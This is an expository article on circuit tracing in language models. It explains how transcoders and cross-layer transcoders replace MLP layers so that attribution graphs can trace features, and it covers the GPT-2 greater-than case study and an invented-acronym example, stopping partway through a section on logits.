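# Circuit Tracing with Transcoders: How Attribution Graphs Decompose a Language Model's Predictions

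## Why MLP layers are hard to trace

Circuit tracing is a method for working out how a language model arrives at a particular next word. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks' internal computations. For a given prompt, the method produces a graph whose nodes represent recognisable pieces of the computation and whose arrows represent the effect of one piece on another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes the best-known version.

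Most of the difficulty comes from the model's multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. These layers hold about two thirds of the parameters (the learned numbers) in a standard transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) develops much of the theory that circuit tracing relies on, but mainly for small models without MLP layers, because the researchers had made so little progress in understanding those layers.

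### From token to prediction

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose the text so far ends in "Barack". The model has a learned vector for that token, called its embedding, which contains hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to.

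Two kinds of layer then alternate. An attention layer brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at "Barack" might come to encode that the text is about an election. An MLP layer processes each position separately. Both kinds read the stream through a matrix multiplication and add their result back into it. No layer overwrites the stream, although a layer can cancel earlier content by adding its negative. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector into logits, the scores that the model gives to candidate next tokens. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. "Obama" should score high here, and part of its score may come from the embedding and unembedding alone, without any layers. Elhage and colleagues found that multiplying these two matrices directly often captures common word pairs.

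Because the residual stream is a sum, an analyst can compute how strongly one layer's output directly feeds a later layer's input by multiplying the first layer's output matrix by the second's input matrix, even when other layers lie between them. This multiplication is not enough for paths that pass through a nonlinear step, where the output does not change in proportion to the input. Transformers have nonlinear steps in the attention layers, the MLP layers and the normalization that rescales the stream before each layer.

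Attention turns out to be manageable. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head does two separable jobs. It first computes an attention pattern, the weights that say how much each position draws from each earlier position. To do this it compares a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at every earlier one, hence the name QK circuit. The head also moves information: it takes a "value" vector from each earlier position, mixes these vectors according to the weights, and writes the result into the stream. This is the OV circuit, for output and value. In symbols, the head adds to position i the vector

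Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_O W_V xⱼ

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, and W_V and W_O are the value and output matrices. The weights A depend on x in a nonlinear way, through a softmax. With A held constant, everything left in the expression is linear.

Elhage and colleagues turned this into a procedure in which they run the model once, record every attention pattern, and then run it again with those patterns held fixed. In a model that has only attention layers, and ignoring normalization, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Ameisen and colleagues also freeze the attention patterns, along with the normalization denominators.

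Freezing attention patterns leaves them unexplained. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes attention as usually open to direct interpretation, but the "induction heads" that Elhage and colleagues found in two-layer models show a limit to this. If a text contains the tokens A B and, later on, A again, an induction head at the second A draws information from the position of B and raises the logit of B. Its OV circuit does the copying. Its QK circuit finds the right position, which it can do only because a head in the layer below has already passed information about each token to the next position. An account that freezes the patterns still shows the copying of B, but not the match between the two As.

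### Circuits and the trouble with neurons

An MLP layer multiplies the residual stream by a matrix, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Each output of the nonlinear function is one neuron's activation, and a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. The simplest such function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Many language models use smoother variants.

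If each neuron had a clear meaning, tracing the network's computation would be laborious but straightforward. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One of its neurons detects cars, using weighted inputs from neurons that detect windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The paper defines a circuit as a subgraph of the network, consisting of a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Claims about a circuit are testable because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights.

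Unlike the car detector, many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes another, in a small language model, that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons seem to be common. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*, a LessWrong post, cites a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues in which neurons in a small language model fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Such neurons make circuits harder to analyze. Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.

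The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. In InceptionV1, for example, the layer after the car detector spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of using a single car neuron. This does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

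*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) produced the effect deliberately by training tiny networks to compress five quantities into two dimensions and then recover them. When all five quantities were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each was usually absent, it stored more than two, along directions no longer at right angles. The geometry favours this, since a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Sharing dimensions this way causes interference, because one active concept looks like a faint trace of several others. Rarer concepts are less often active together, and a nonlinearity such as ReLU can filter out small traces.

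Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition, going as far as networks in which only one neuron is active at a time, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explain this with an example of a single on-off neuron and four equally likely contexts, A to D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only in context A, the model predicts perfectly there and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires in two contexts, even without superposition. They concluded that changing the architecture was not a viable solution. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) has since tried this approach again, with a model whose MLP layers keep exactly K neurons active to force the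 neurons to specialise. For models that already exist, the remaining option is to find the concepts after training.

### Sparse autoencoders

The standard tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which Bricken and colleagues and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, developed in parallel. It is a small network, trained separately, that takes a vector of activations x from the language model and tries to reproduce it by way of a much longer list of numbers f, most of which are zero:

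f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + D f

E and D are learned matrices, the encoder and the decoder, and b and c are learned offsets. Each entry of f is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of D is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction x̂. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the sum of the entries of f. The penalty makes the autoencoder tend to reconstruct each activation vector from few features. Without it, training would not single out a useful decomposition, because infinitely many combinations of a few thousand directions can add up to the same 512 numbers.

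Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, using 8 billion activation samples. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and studied one with 4,096 in detail. Most of its features were easier to interpret than the neurons. Since this work, "feature" has usually meant one unit of a trained dictionary, rather than any meaningful direction in a layer (often a single neuron), as in *Zoom In*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists known defects of such dictionaries: features that never activate, duplicated features, and features that change when training restarts from a different random seed.

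### The nonlinearity in between

If an MLP layer lies between an early feature and a later one, there may be no single answer to how strongly the first affects the second, even when both features are readable. This can happen even if the MLP layer has only two neurons.

Suppose an early feature adds 1 to a quantity x in the residual stream when it is active, and the rest of the prompt contributes r. An MLP layer with two neurons computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. A later feature reads that sum.

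| Rest of the prompt (r) | Sum without the early feature | Sum with the early feature | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| −2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The weights and the early feature's activation are the same in all three rows, yet the early feature excites the later one on one prompt, inhibits it on another and has no effect on a third. Taking the slope of the function at the current input does not fully solve the problem. In the last row the slope is −1, so a linear estimate gives an effect of −1, but the true effect is zero because adding 1 moves x across the kink at zero.

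An MLP layer in a real model has thousands of neurons, and a feature from a sparse autoencoder typically depends on many of them. According to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), an analyst must either include all those neurons, which makes the circuit too large to read, or lose the ability to separate what happens on one input from what the model does in general.

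Researchers first relied on approximations. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used linear estimates to find the autoencoder features that mattered most for a behaviour and the connections between them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and colleagues (2024), in *Case Studies in Reverse-Engineering Sparse Autoencoder Features*, took the gradient of a feature through the MLP layer, which varies with the input, and used it to trace five features in models of one and two layers. The method worked well for one feature that appeared, from the examples that activated it most, to respond to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark. Tracing its inputs revealed that an unrelated Hindi character activated it too. The method failed for a feature that fires on the ending "'t", where the gradient suggested that attention was irrelevant but an experiment that swapped in activations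 from other inputs suggested that it mattered. Such errors should grow with depth, since a path through several MLP layers needs one approximation for each.

Circuit tracing replaces each MLP layer with a transcoder, a wide and sparsely active network trained to predict the layer's output from its input. The transcoder's features take the place of the layer's nonlinear computation, so with attention patterns and normalization frozen for a given prompt, each feature's direct effect on the input to a later feature is linear.

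A transcoder is still nonlinear, but the nonlinearity is inside its features, where an analyst can see it. In the two-neuron example, a transcoder could learn one feature for "x is positive" and another for "x is negative". The early feature always raises the first feature's input by 1 and lowers the second's by 1. Only one of the two is active on a given prompt, and the prompt's graph shows which. Individual neurons could serve as nodes in the same way, but far more of them would be active at once, and many would be polysemantic.

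Replacing autoencoders with transcoders also changes the kind of claim a researcher is making. An autoencoder describes what a model represents by turning a set of activations into a more readable list of what they contain, while a transcoder is meant to describe how the model computes one set of activations from another. Olah (2025), in the informal note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, admits to underappreciating at the time how radical this change was. If an autoencoder's features are readable and add up to the right activations, they are a valid account of what those activations contain, even if they make the computation awkward to follow. But a transcoder can have readable features and small errors on its training data and still reach the right output by different steps from the model's own, in which case its output may differ from the model's on unfamiliar inputs.

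## The greater-than task in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, worked out which attention heads and MLP layers produce this behaviour. A year later, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* used the same task to test transcoders. The researchers could compare their results with the 2023 analysis to see whether transcoders led to the same components and made the MLP layers easier to understand.

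### The circuit before transcoders

Hanna and colleagues generated sentences from one template, varying the noun (120 of them, such as "war" or "pilgrimage"), the century and the start year. They used only years that GPT-2's tokenizer splits in two, so that "1732" becomes "17" and "32" and the answer is a single two-digit token. For a start year YY, they scored the model by its probability difference:

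Σ (p_y for y > YY) − Σ (p_y for y ≤ YY)

Here p_y is the probability the model gives to end year y. The score ranges from −100% to 100%, and GPT-2 averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences.

The circuit was found with path patching, which changes what one component passes to another and leaves the other connections alone. The replacement signal came from running the model on the same sentence with the last two digits of the start year changed to 01. If the original start year ends in 32, a component that normally favours years after 32 then favours years after 01, and the score drops if the model was relying on that component.

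The search found a circuit of seven attention heads and MLP layers 8 to 11, the last four of the model's twelve. The heads attend to the start year from the end of the sentence and copy the year there. The MLP layers then use it to make later years more likely. When the circuit received the real sentence and the rest of the model received the 01 version, the score was still 72.7%. Swapping the two inputs lowered it to −36.6%.

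The MLP layers were harder to explain. Most of the 3,072 neurons in layer 10's MLP hardly matter for this task. Each neuron changes the logits in a fixed pattern, and its activation only scales that pattern. Since the correct pattern depends on the start year, no single neuron can compute greater-than. When Hanna and colleagues added up the effects of the ten most important neurons, the sum roughly computed greater-than, and including more neurons made the cutoff sharper.

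### What a transcoder computes

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained one transcoder for each MLP layer of GPT-2 small. A transcoder takes the MLP layer's input x at one token position and computes

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

As in a sparse autoencoder, z holds the feature activations, and each column of W_dec is the decoder vector that one feature adds to the output. The matching row of W_enc is the feature's encoder vector, and its dot product with x, plus an offset, determines how active the feature is. These are per-layer transcoders (PLTs), so each feature writes only to the output of its own layer, unlike the features of the cross-layer transcoders that came later.

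The difference from an autoencoder lies in the target, since training minimises

‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The second term, called an L1 penalty, is the same sparsity penalty that autoencoders use. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the approximation worse.

GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. Each transcoder for the model had 24,576 features, eight times the number of neurons in the layer. Training took about half an hour on one GPU and used 60 million tokens of web text.

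### From one feature to another

Suppose a feature in an early layer has activation z and decoder vector d, and a feature in a later layer has encoder vector e. The later feature's input is the dot product of e with the residual stream, plus an offset. Because the stream is a sum, the dot product splits into one term per contributor. The early feature wrote z times d, and its term is therefore

z × (d · e)

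If the early feature has an activation of 2.0 and the dot product is 0.5, it contributes 1.0 to the later feature's input. On another prompt its activation might be 0.4, for a contribution of 0.2, or zero, for no contribution. The dot product stays at 0.5 on every prompt because both vectors are fixed once training ends. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda call the activation input-dependent and the dot product input-invariant.

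With this separation, an analyst can multiply the two factors to measure how much a feature for Polish surnames, for example, helped to activate a later feature on one prompt. The dot products alone show which other features could have done the same, such as one for English surnames, without finding prompts that contain English surnames. This does not work for autoencoder features, because their connections through an MLP layer change with the prompt. Even a connection with a large dot product may not matter in practice, because the two features may never be active together, a problem known as interference.

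The formula describes the later feature's input before the ReLU, so it explains an activation only when that feature is active. It also leaves out normalization, whose scale varies with the prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda treat normalization as multiplication by a constant that they measure on the prompt. This constant is the same for all direct contributions to a given feature at a given position, so it does not change their ranking.

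When the early feature is at a different token position, its signal has to pass through an attention head. With the head's matrices W_V and W_O and the attention weight A between the two positions, the contribution becomes

A × z × (W_O W_V d · e)

If the attention weight is 0.5, the activation is 2.0, and the dot product after applying the head's matrices is 0.5, the contribution is 0.5 × 2.0 × 0.5 = 0.5. The attention weight A depends on the prompt, as the activation z does, and the method holds A fixed. The dot product again depends only on the weights of the model and the transcoders.

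### Searching for paths

A feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 has well over a hundred thousand features below it at every token position, so Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda search greedily. They run the model on a prompt, record its activations, and compute how much every earlier feature, attention head and token embedding contributes to the feature they want to explain. They keep the largest few contributors and compute what contributed to each of those, counting only the part that reaches the target feature. After each round, they discard all but the strongest paths. They stop when the paths reach a set length and merge them into one graph, counting shared segments only once. The search never returns to a path it has dropped, so it can miss an influence made up of many small contributions.

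An analyst still has to know what the features mean to read the graph. For first-layer features, the weights are often enough to work this out. The dot product of a feature's encoder vector with a token's embedding measures how strongly that token directly activates the feature. The paper calls the set of these dot products over the whole vocabulary, more than 50,000 tokens in GPT-2, a de-embedding.

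One first-layer feature had its highest scores for the surname endings "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". The researchers concluded that it generally responds to Polish surnames, although "chenko" is typically Ukrainian and "oglu" Turkish. De-embeddings become less informative in deeper layers because most of a feature's input has already passed through other layers.

### The greater-than features

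On a single prompt, the path search gave high attributions to transcoder features in layer 10, which received their signal from earlier features through head 1 of layer 9. Hanna and colleagues had identified the same layer and head.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda then ran all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17" and ranked the layer 10 features by how much their activation varied with the start year. They traced the top features back through the head to the first layer, where the strongest connections came from features with two-digit numbers at the top of their de-embeddings. This also held for the input-invariant connections, which involve no prompt. Only 100 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence.

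Two curves over the years 00 to 99 describe each layer 10 feature. The first estimates how strongly each start year activates the feature, based on the de-embeddings of the first-layer features that feed it. The second uses direct logit attribution, which combines the feature's decoder vector with the unembedding matrix, to show how much the feature raises or lowers the logit of each end year. For the three features whose activation varied most, the curves match what the task requires. Each feature raises the logits of years after the start years that activate it most, and lowers the logits of years before them.

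Like a neuron, a transcoder feature can only scale one fixed pattern of logits. But a feature's pattern makes sense on its own, because the feature responds to start years in a certain range and makes later years more likely. A handful of these features, active on different ranges, together approximate the greater-than operation.

To compare transcoder features with neurons, the researchers took the 100 features and the 100 neurons in layer 10 whose activations varied most over the prompts. They kept the top k of each, set the rest to zero and measured the probability difference. With fewer than 24 units, the features did better than the neurons. Adding the 24th feature, feature 5315, sharply lowered the transcoder's score. That feature raises the logits of all years about equally, so it doesn't help separate later years from earlier ones. Without it, a few features recovered most of the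 model's performance, and matching them took many more neurons.

Several caveats weaken this result. The researchers removed feature 5315 after seeing that it hurt the score. They also ranked neurons by how much each one varied. Ranking them by their measured effect on the answer, as Hanna and colleagues had done, might have made the neurons perform better. Even the complete transcoder did not match the original MLP layer. The comparison also covers a fairly narrow range of scores, because the other MLP layers do part of the same work and kept the score above 60% even with layer 10's MLP removed.

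Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features closely match single neurons, so the contrast between features and neurons may also be less sharp than it seemed.

Hanna and colleagues had also found a mistake that fits the transcoder account. Given "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17", GPT-2 should prefer earlier years, but it prefers later ones, and they traced this error to the same circuit. Features that respond to a start year and make later years more likely would produce this error if the attention head passed them the year regardless of the wording. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda did not test reversed sentences like this one.

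### Interpreting features without seeing the text

An analyst who knows what a circuit is supposed to do may notice only the evidence that fits. To guard against this, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda picked nine features at random from the layer 8 transcoder and tried to work out what each responds to without reading any text that activated it. They could use weights, activations and circuits, but knew each prompt only by its index number.

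The first-layer features active on a prompt often reveal its words, so in seven of the nine cases the researchers also barred themselves from looking at which ones were active.

The most detailed success was feature 355. Its strongest inputs at the current position came from first-layer features for semicolons. Attention heads also carried input from features for an opening bracket, a surname and a year at earlier positions. The researchers guessed that feature 355 responds to semicolons in academic citations, and the texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

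By their own count, they got five features right, two mostly right and two wrong. One of the five was a feature that they predicted would be largely uninterpretable, and it was. The errors were of different kinds:

- They took feature 9030 to respond to biology as a subject of study. It also responds to chemistry, psychology and economics, so the guess was too narrow.
- They took feature 479 to respond to phrases like "with a total estimated". It turned out to depend on local context more generally, and most of its input arrived through attention heads, where they found the connections harder to interpret.
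- They expected feature 235 to respond to past-tense synonyms of "to catch", but it responds only to the word "caught". They counted this one as mostly right.

Feature 235 also exposed a failure of the transcoders. In the original model, it responds to "caught" mainly as a participle, with an activation of 20.0 on "He was caught" and only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". Replacing all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders changed these activations to 16.5 and 9.0. A circuit built from the transcoders would therefore understate how sharply the original layers distinguish the two uses.

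In the same kind of test, replacing the earlier layers reduced the citation feature's activation from 12.5 to 4.9 on one short citation. This suggests that errors that look small in one layer can build up over several.

### Transcoders and sparse autoencoders

The greater-than results would be less useful if transcoder features were generally harder to interpret than autoencoder features, or if transcoders approximated the model less well. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda tested the first possibility on Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. They drew 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an autoencoder trained on the inputs of the same MLP layer. They shuffled the features and judged how interpretable each one was from the texts that activated it most, without knowing whether it came from the transcoder or the autoencoder.

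| Judgement | Transcoder features | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

With samples this small, a gap of three features could easily be due to chance. The difference was larger among the interpretable features, where 16 from the autoencoder and only 6 from the transcoder seemed to respond to a single token regardless of context. The two dictionaries had a similar L0, the average number of features active per token (48 for the autoencoder and 44 for the transcoder), and the model predicted text about equally well with either in place.

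The second test measured how much the model's predictions worsen when the output of a transcoder, or of an autoencoder trained on the MLP layer's output, replaces the layer's true output. The researchers trained several of each with different values of λ and plotted the model's prediction loss against L0 for one layer each of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. The transcoders' curves were as good as the autoencoders' or better in all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size.

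However, they had chosen the learning rate to suit the transcoders, which may have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. A single layer also has little effect on the loss. In GPT-2 small, even replacing the layer's output with its average raised the loss by at most about 0.1, so this test cannot detect the build-up of errors seen in the blind case studies.

It is somewhat surprising that transcoders keep up with autoencoders, because a transcoder, unlike an autoencoder, has to produce a vector it never receives as input. *Sparse Transformer* suggests that this harder task leads to better features. In its small model, trained on children's stories, each MLP layer's output is by design a sum of eight vectors from a known set of 8,192, so the correct features are known. The researchers trained a transcoder and an autoencoder on one layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time.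 The normalized error was 0.010 for the transcoder and 0.038 for the autoencoder.

They also compared each true vector with the closest one each method had learned, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. The similarity averaged 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. The ranking stayed the same when they changed the number of active features and the way of enforcing sparsity.

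Their explanation is that an autoencoder can reconstruct a vector from any convenient set of directions, whereas a transcoder must also predict from the input when each direction is needed. With an average of 0.709, many of the true vectors were still only partly recovered, even though the model had only five layers and the transcoder's size and sparsity matched the true ones. Transcoders for ordinary language models lack this advantage because nobody knows the right number of features in advance.

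*DifFRACT* (2026) reports similar evidence from an image-generation model. It compared transcoders with autoencoders at three depths, separately for the model's text and image streams. At equal sparsity, the transcoders' error was comparable to or modestly lower than the autoencoders' in all six cases.

### Skip transcoders

*Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) makes the strongest claim for transcoder features. It uses automated scores instead of human judges. A language model writes a description of a feature from texts that activate it, and the score measures how well the description predicts the feature's activity on other text. Transcoder features scored higher on average than autoencoder features from the same model. This result favors transcoders more clearly than the near-tie between 41 and 38, but it evaluates features one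 at a time and provides little evidence about the circuits that connect them.

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) notes in summarising the work that transcoders sometimes reconstructed less accurately than autoencoders. One reason is their sparsity. If 50 features are active on some input, a small change in that input can move the transcoder's output in at most 50 independent directions. The MLP layer's output can move in many more because the layer has thousands of neurons.

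Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose therefore added a linear connection straight from input to output, creating the skip transcoder:

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec + W_skip x

The matrix W_skip is the same for every input. It starts at zero, and during training it comes to capture the roughly linear part of the layer's behaviour, leaving the features to account for the rest. Adding it improved the reconstruction without lowering the features' interpretability scores.

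The connection between two features still splits into an activation and a fixed factor, because the new term is linear. But an early feature can now influence a later one through the skip matrices of the layers in between, without passing through any feature in those layers. This influence appears in a graph as a direct effect, with no readable feature to explain how the intermediate layers changed it.

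In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) see this as an advantage. They argue that when a layer only passes a concept along or rotates it, a linear map describes this more faithfully than new features would, and attributions become cleaner. They released skip transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, along with versions without the skip connection.

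## An invented acronym, traced step by step

Ameisen and colleagues explain how to build an attribution graph by working through one prompt, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N". An 18-layer research model at Anthropic completes it with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model probably has to work out the acronym instead of recalling it.

The tokenizer marks capital letters with a separate Caps Lock token, so the prompt ends in an opening bracket, the Caps Lock token and "n". The model gives a probability of 99.2% to the answer, the single token "dag". Because it outputs all three letters at once, it must have combined the initials of three words at the "n" position.

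Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda traced the strongest paths backwards through GPT-2 and left out whatever their transcoders failed to reproduce. The graph for the acronym includes this kind of error, so it can account for the whole input to every feature.

### The cross-layer transcoder

The GPT-2 analysis used per-layer transcoders. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) also has a set of features for each layer. Each feature reads the residual stream at its own layer but writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, using a separate decoder vector for each. If several layers of the original model amplify the same signal, one CLT feature can represent all of that amplification.

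If x_ℓ is the residual stream at the input to the MLP in layer ℓ, the activations of that layer's features are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and turns it into zero otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.4 becomes 0 and an input of 2 stays 2.

The CLT's estimate of the layer's true MLP output, y_ℓ, adds up what the features of this layer and all earlier layers write there:

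ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ a_1 + W_dec,2→ℓ a_2 + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

The 18-layer model has no MLP in its first layer, layer 0, so its CLT covers layers 1 to 17. A feature in layer 1 has 17 decoder vectors, and a feature in layer 17 has one.

Training adjusts all the layers together to minimise the sum of two losses. The reconstruction loss is the squared error, summed over layers:

L_MSE = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

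The sparsity loss runs over every feature i in every layer:

L_sparsity = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖W_dec,ℓ,i‖ · a_ℓ,i)

Here ‖W_dec,ℓ,i‖ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined into one, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. If c times the decoder length is 1, an activation of 3 gives a tanh of 0.995 and an activation of 6 gives only slightly more, whereas the L1 penalty used for GPT-2 would double. The penalty therefore comes closer to counting active features than to adding up their activations. Without the decoder length in the formula, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the CLT's activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to match.

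Ameisen and colleagues found this combination modestly better than the alternatives they tried, but they expect other choices to work about as well. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes a different approach, which fixes the total number of active features across layers and lets the number in each layer vary.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features and was trained on about 3 billion tokens. On average, 88 features are active per token. The normalised reconstruction error is about 11.5%.

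### The replacement model

Substituting the CLT for the MLP layers produces the replacement model. It runs like the original except at each MLP layer, where it computes that layer's feature activations from the current residual stream and uses ŷ_ℓ as the MLP output. The attention layers still compute their own patterns.

This is a harder task than the one the CLT was trained for. During training, every encoder reads the original model's residual stream. In the replacement model, every layer after the first MLP reads a stream that already contains reconstruction errors, so its features receive inputs unlike those in training. Errors can then build up, as they seemed to do in GPT-2.

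To test the replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues compared its most likely next token with the original model's. With the largest CLT, the two agreed on 50% of prompts. The prompts were short passages from a public collection of training-style text. To exclude "boring" tokens, which are easy to predict, the researchers kept only passages where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence.

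The filter makes the figure hard to apply to ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict and agreement is probably higher. It also means the original model was right on every prompt in the set, so every disagreement was a mistake by the replacement model.

### The local replacement model

A substitute that fails on half of these prompts is not accurate enough to explain a particular prediction. For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model. At every layer and token position, it adds back the error that the CLT made there on this prompt:

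ε = y − ŷ

It also takes the attention patterns and normalization denominators from the original model's run on the prompt and holds them fixed.

On this prompt, the local replacement model's internal activations and logits exactly match the original's. Both models start with the same token embeddings, so the first MLP layer's features receive the same input and produce the same ŷ that the researchers used to calculate the error ε. Adding ε to ŷ gives y, the original layer's output. The next layer therefore also receives the same input as in the original, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the logits.

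The error terms alone guarantee this match, because the attention layers would compute the original patterns as long as the residual stream is unchanged. The patterns are frozen so that every step between one feature and the next is linear.

However, an exact match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way. A CLT whose features never activated would also match, because the error term ε would then equal the entire MLP output. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point but can differ from it elsewhere. If the prompt said "Financial" instead of "Digital", the error terms from the original prompt would no longer be correct.

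Changing something inside both models and comparing their responses can reveal a difference in mechanism. Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which the responses agree.

### Nodes

The attribution graph describes the local replacement model and has four types of node:

- An embedding node stands for one token of the prompt and carries that token's embedding.
- A feature node stands for one feature that is active at one token position. A feature that is active at two positions has two nodes.
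- An error node stands for one layer at one position and carries the vector ε. It has no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains where the error came from.
- An output node stands for a candidate next token. The researchers include the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to 95%, with a maximum of ten.

The acronym graph has only one output node, "dag", because the model gives that token a probability of 99.2%. The prompt has eight tokens, so at the average of 88 active features per token, the graph would have about 700 feature nodes. It would also have 136 error nodes, one for each token at each of the 17 MLP layers. The researchers prune such graphs to the most influential nodes and edges before interpreting them.

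### Edges

An edge gives the direct effect of one node on the input of another. Suppose feature s is active in layer 3 at "Digital", and feature t is active in layer 13 at the final "n". Feature s writes to the residual stream at "Digital" in every layer from 3 to 17. Only what it writes in layers 3 to 12 can reach t, because t reads its input in layer 13.

Each of these contributions can take many routes to the "n". At every attention layer on the way, it can stay in the residual stream unchanged or pass through an attention head, which multiplies it by the head's matrices W_O W_V and by the frozen attention weight. The effect of a route is the product of its steps. Adding up all the routes gives a single matrix, J_ℓ, which maps a vector from layer ℓ at "Digital" to the point where t reads the stream. J_ℓ is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the later stream with respect to the earlier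 one, with attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs held constant.

If s has activation a_s and decoder vectors d_s,ℓ, and t has encoder vector e_t, the edge weight is

A(s→t) = a_s × Σ_ℓ e_t · (J_ℓ d_s,ℓ)

where ℓ runs from the layer of s to the layer just before t. The sum after a_s is a virtual weight, so named because it is not one of the original model's own parameters. If both features are at the same position and the signal travels only through the residual stream, J_ℓ is the identity matrix, apart from the frozen normalization factor. The formula then reduces to the activation times a dot product, as in GPT-2, except that several decoder vectors take the place of one. An embedding or error node has no activation or decoder vectors, so its own vector takes their place.

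Holding the MLP outputs constant keeps routes through other features out of J_ℓ. Those routes appear in the graph as chains of edges. An edge combines every head and layer that carries the direct signal, so its weight does not show which heads or layers matter.

The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the number that goes into JumpReLU. As in the GPT-2 analysis, the dot product of e_t with the residual stream splits into one term per contributor. The error nodes now make the sum complete, because each MLP output in the local replacement model consists of feature contributions and an error. The pre-activation h_t is therefore

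h_t = Σ_s A(s→t)

Here, s runs over all nodes in earlier layers at the same or earlier positions. JumpReLU does not change a number above its threshold, so for an active feature the edges also add up to the activation.

Any constant offsets in the model or transcoder add contributions that don't depend on any node, and *DifFRACT* keeps these separate. The identity also works without a CLT. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses it with per-layer transcoders, where each feature has only one decoder vector to include in the sum.

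### How the graph divides up a logit

An output node works like a feature node, but uses a vector from the unembedding matrix in place of the encoder vector. The logit of "dag" is the dot product of the final, normalised residual stream with the matrix's vector for "dag". For the graph, the researchers subtract the average of all tokens' vectors from the "dag" vector. The dot product then measures how far the logit of "dag" is above the average logit.

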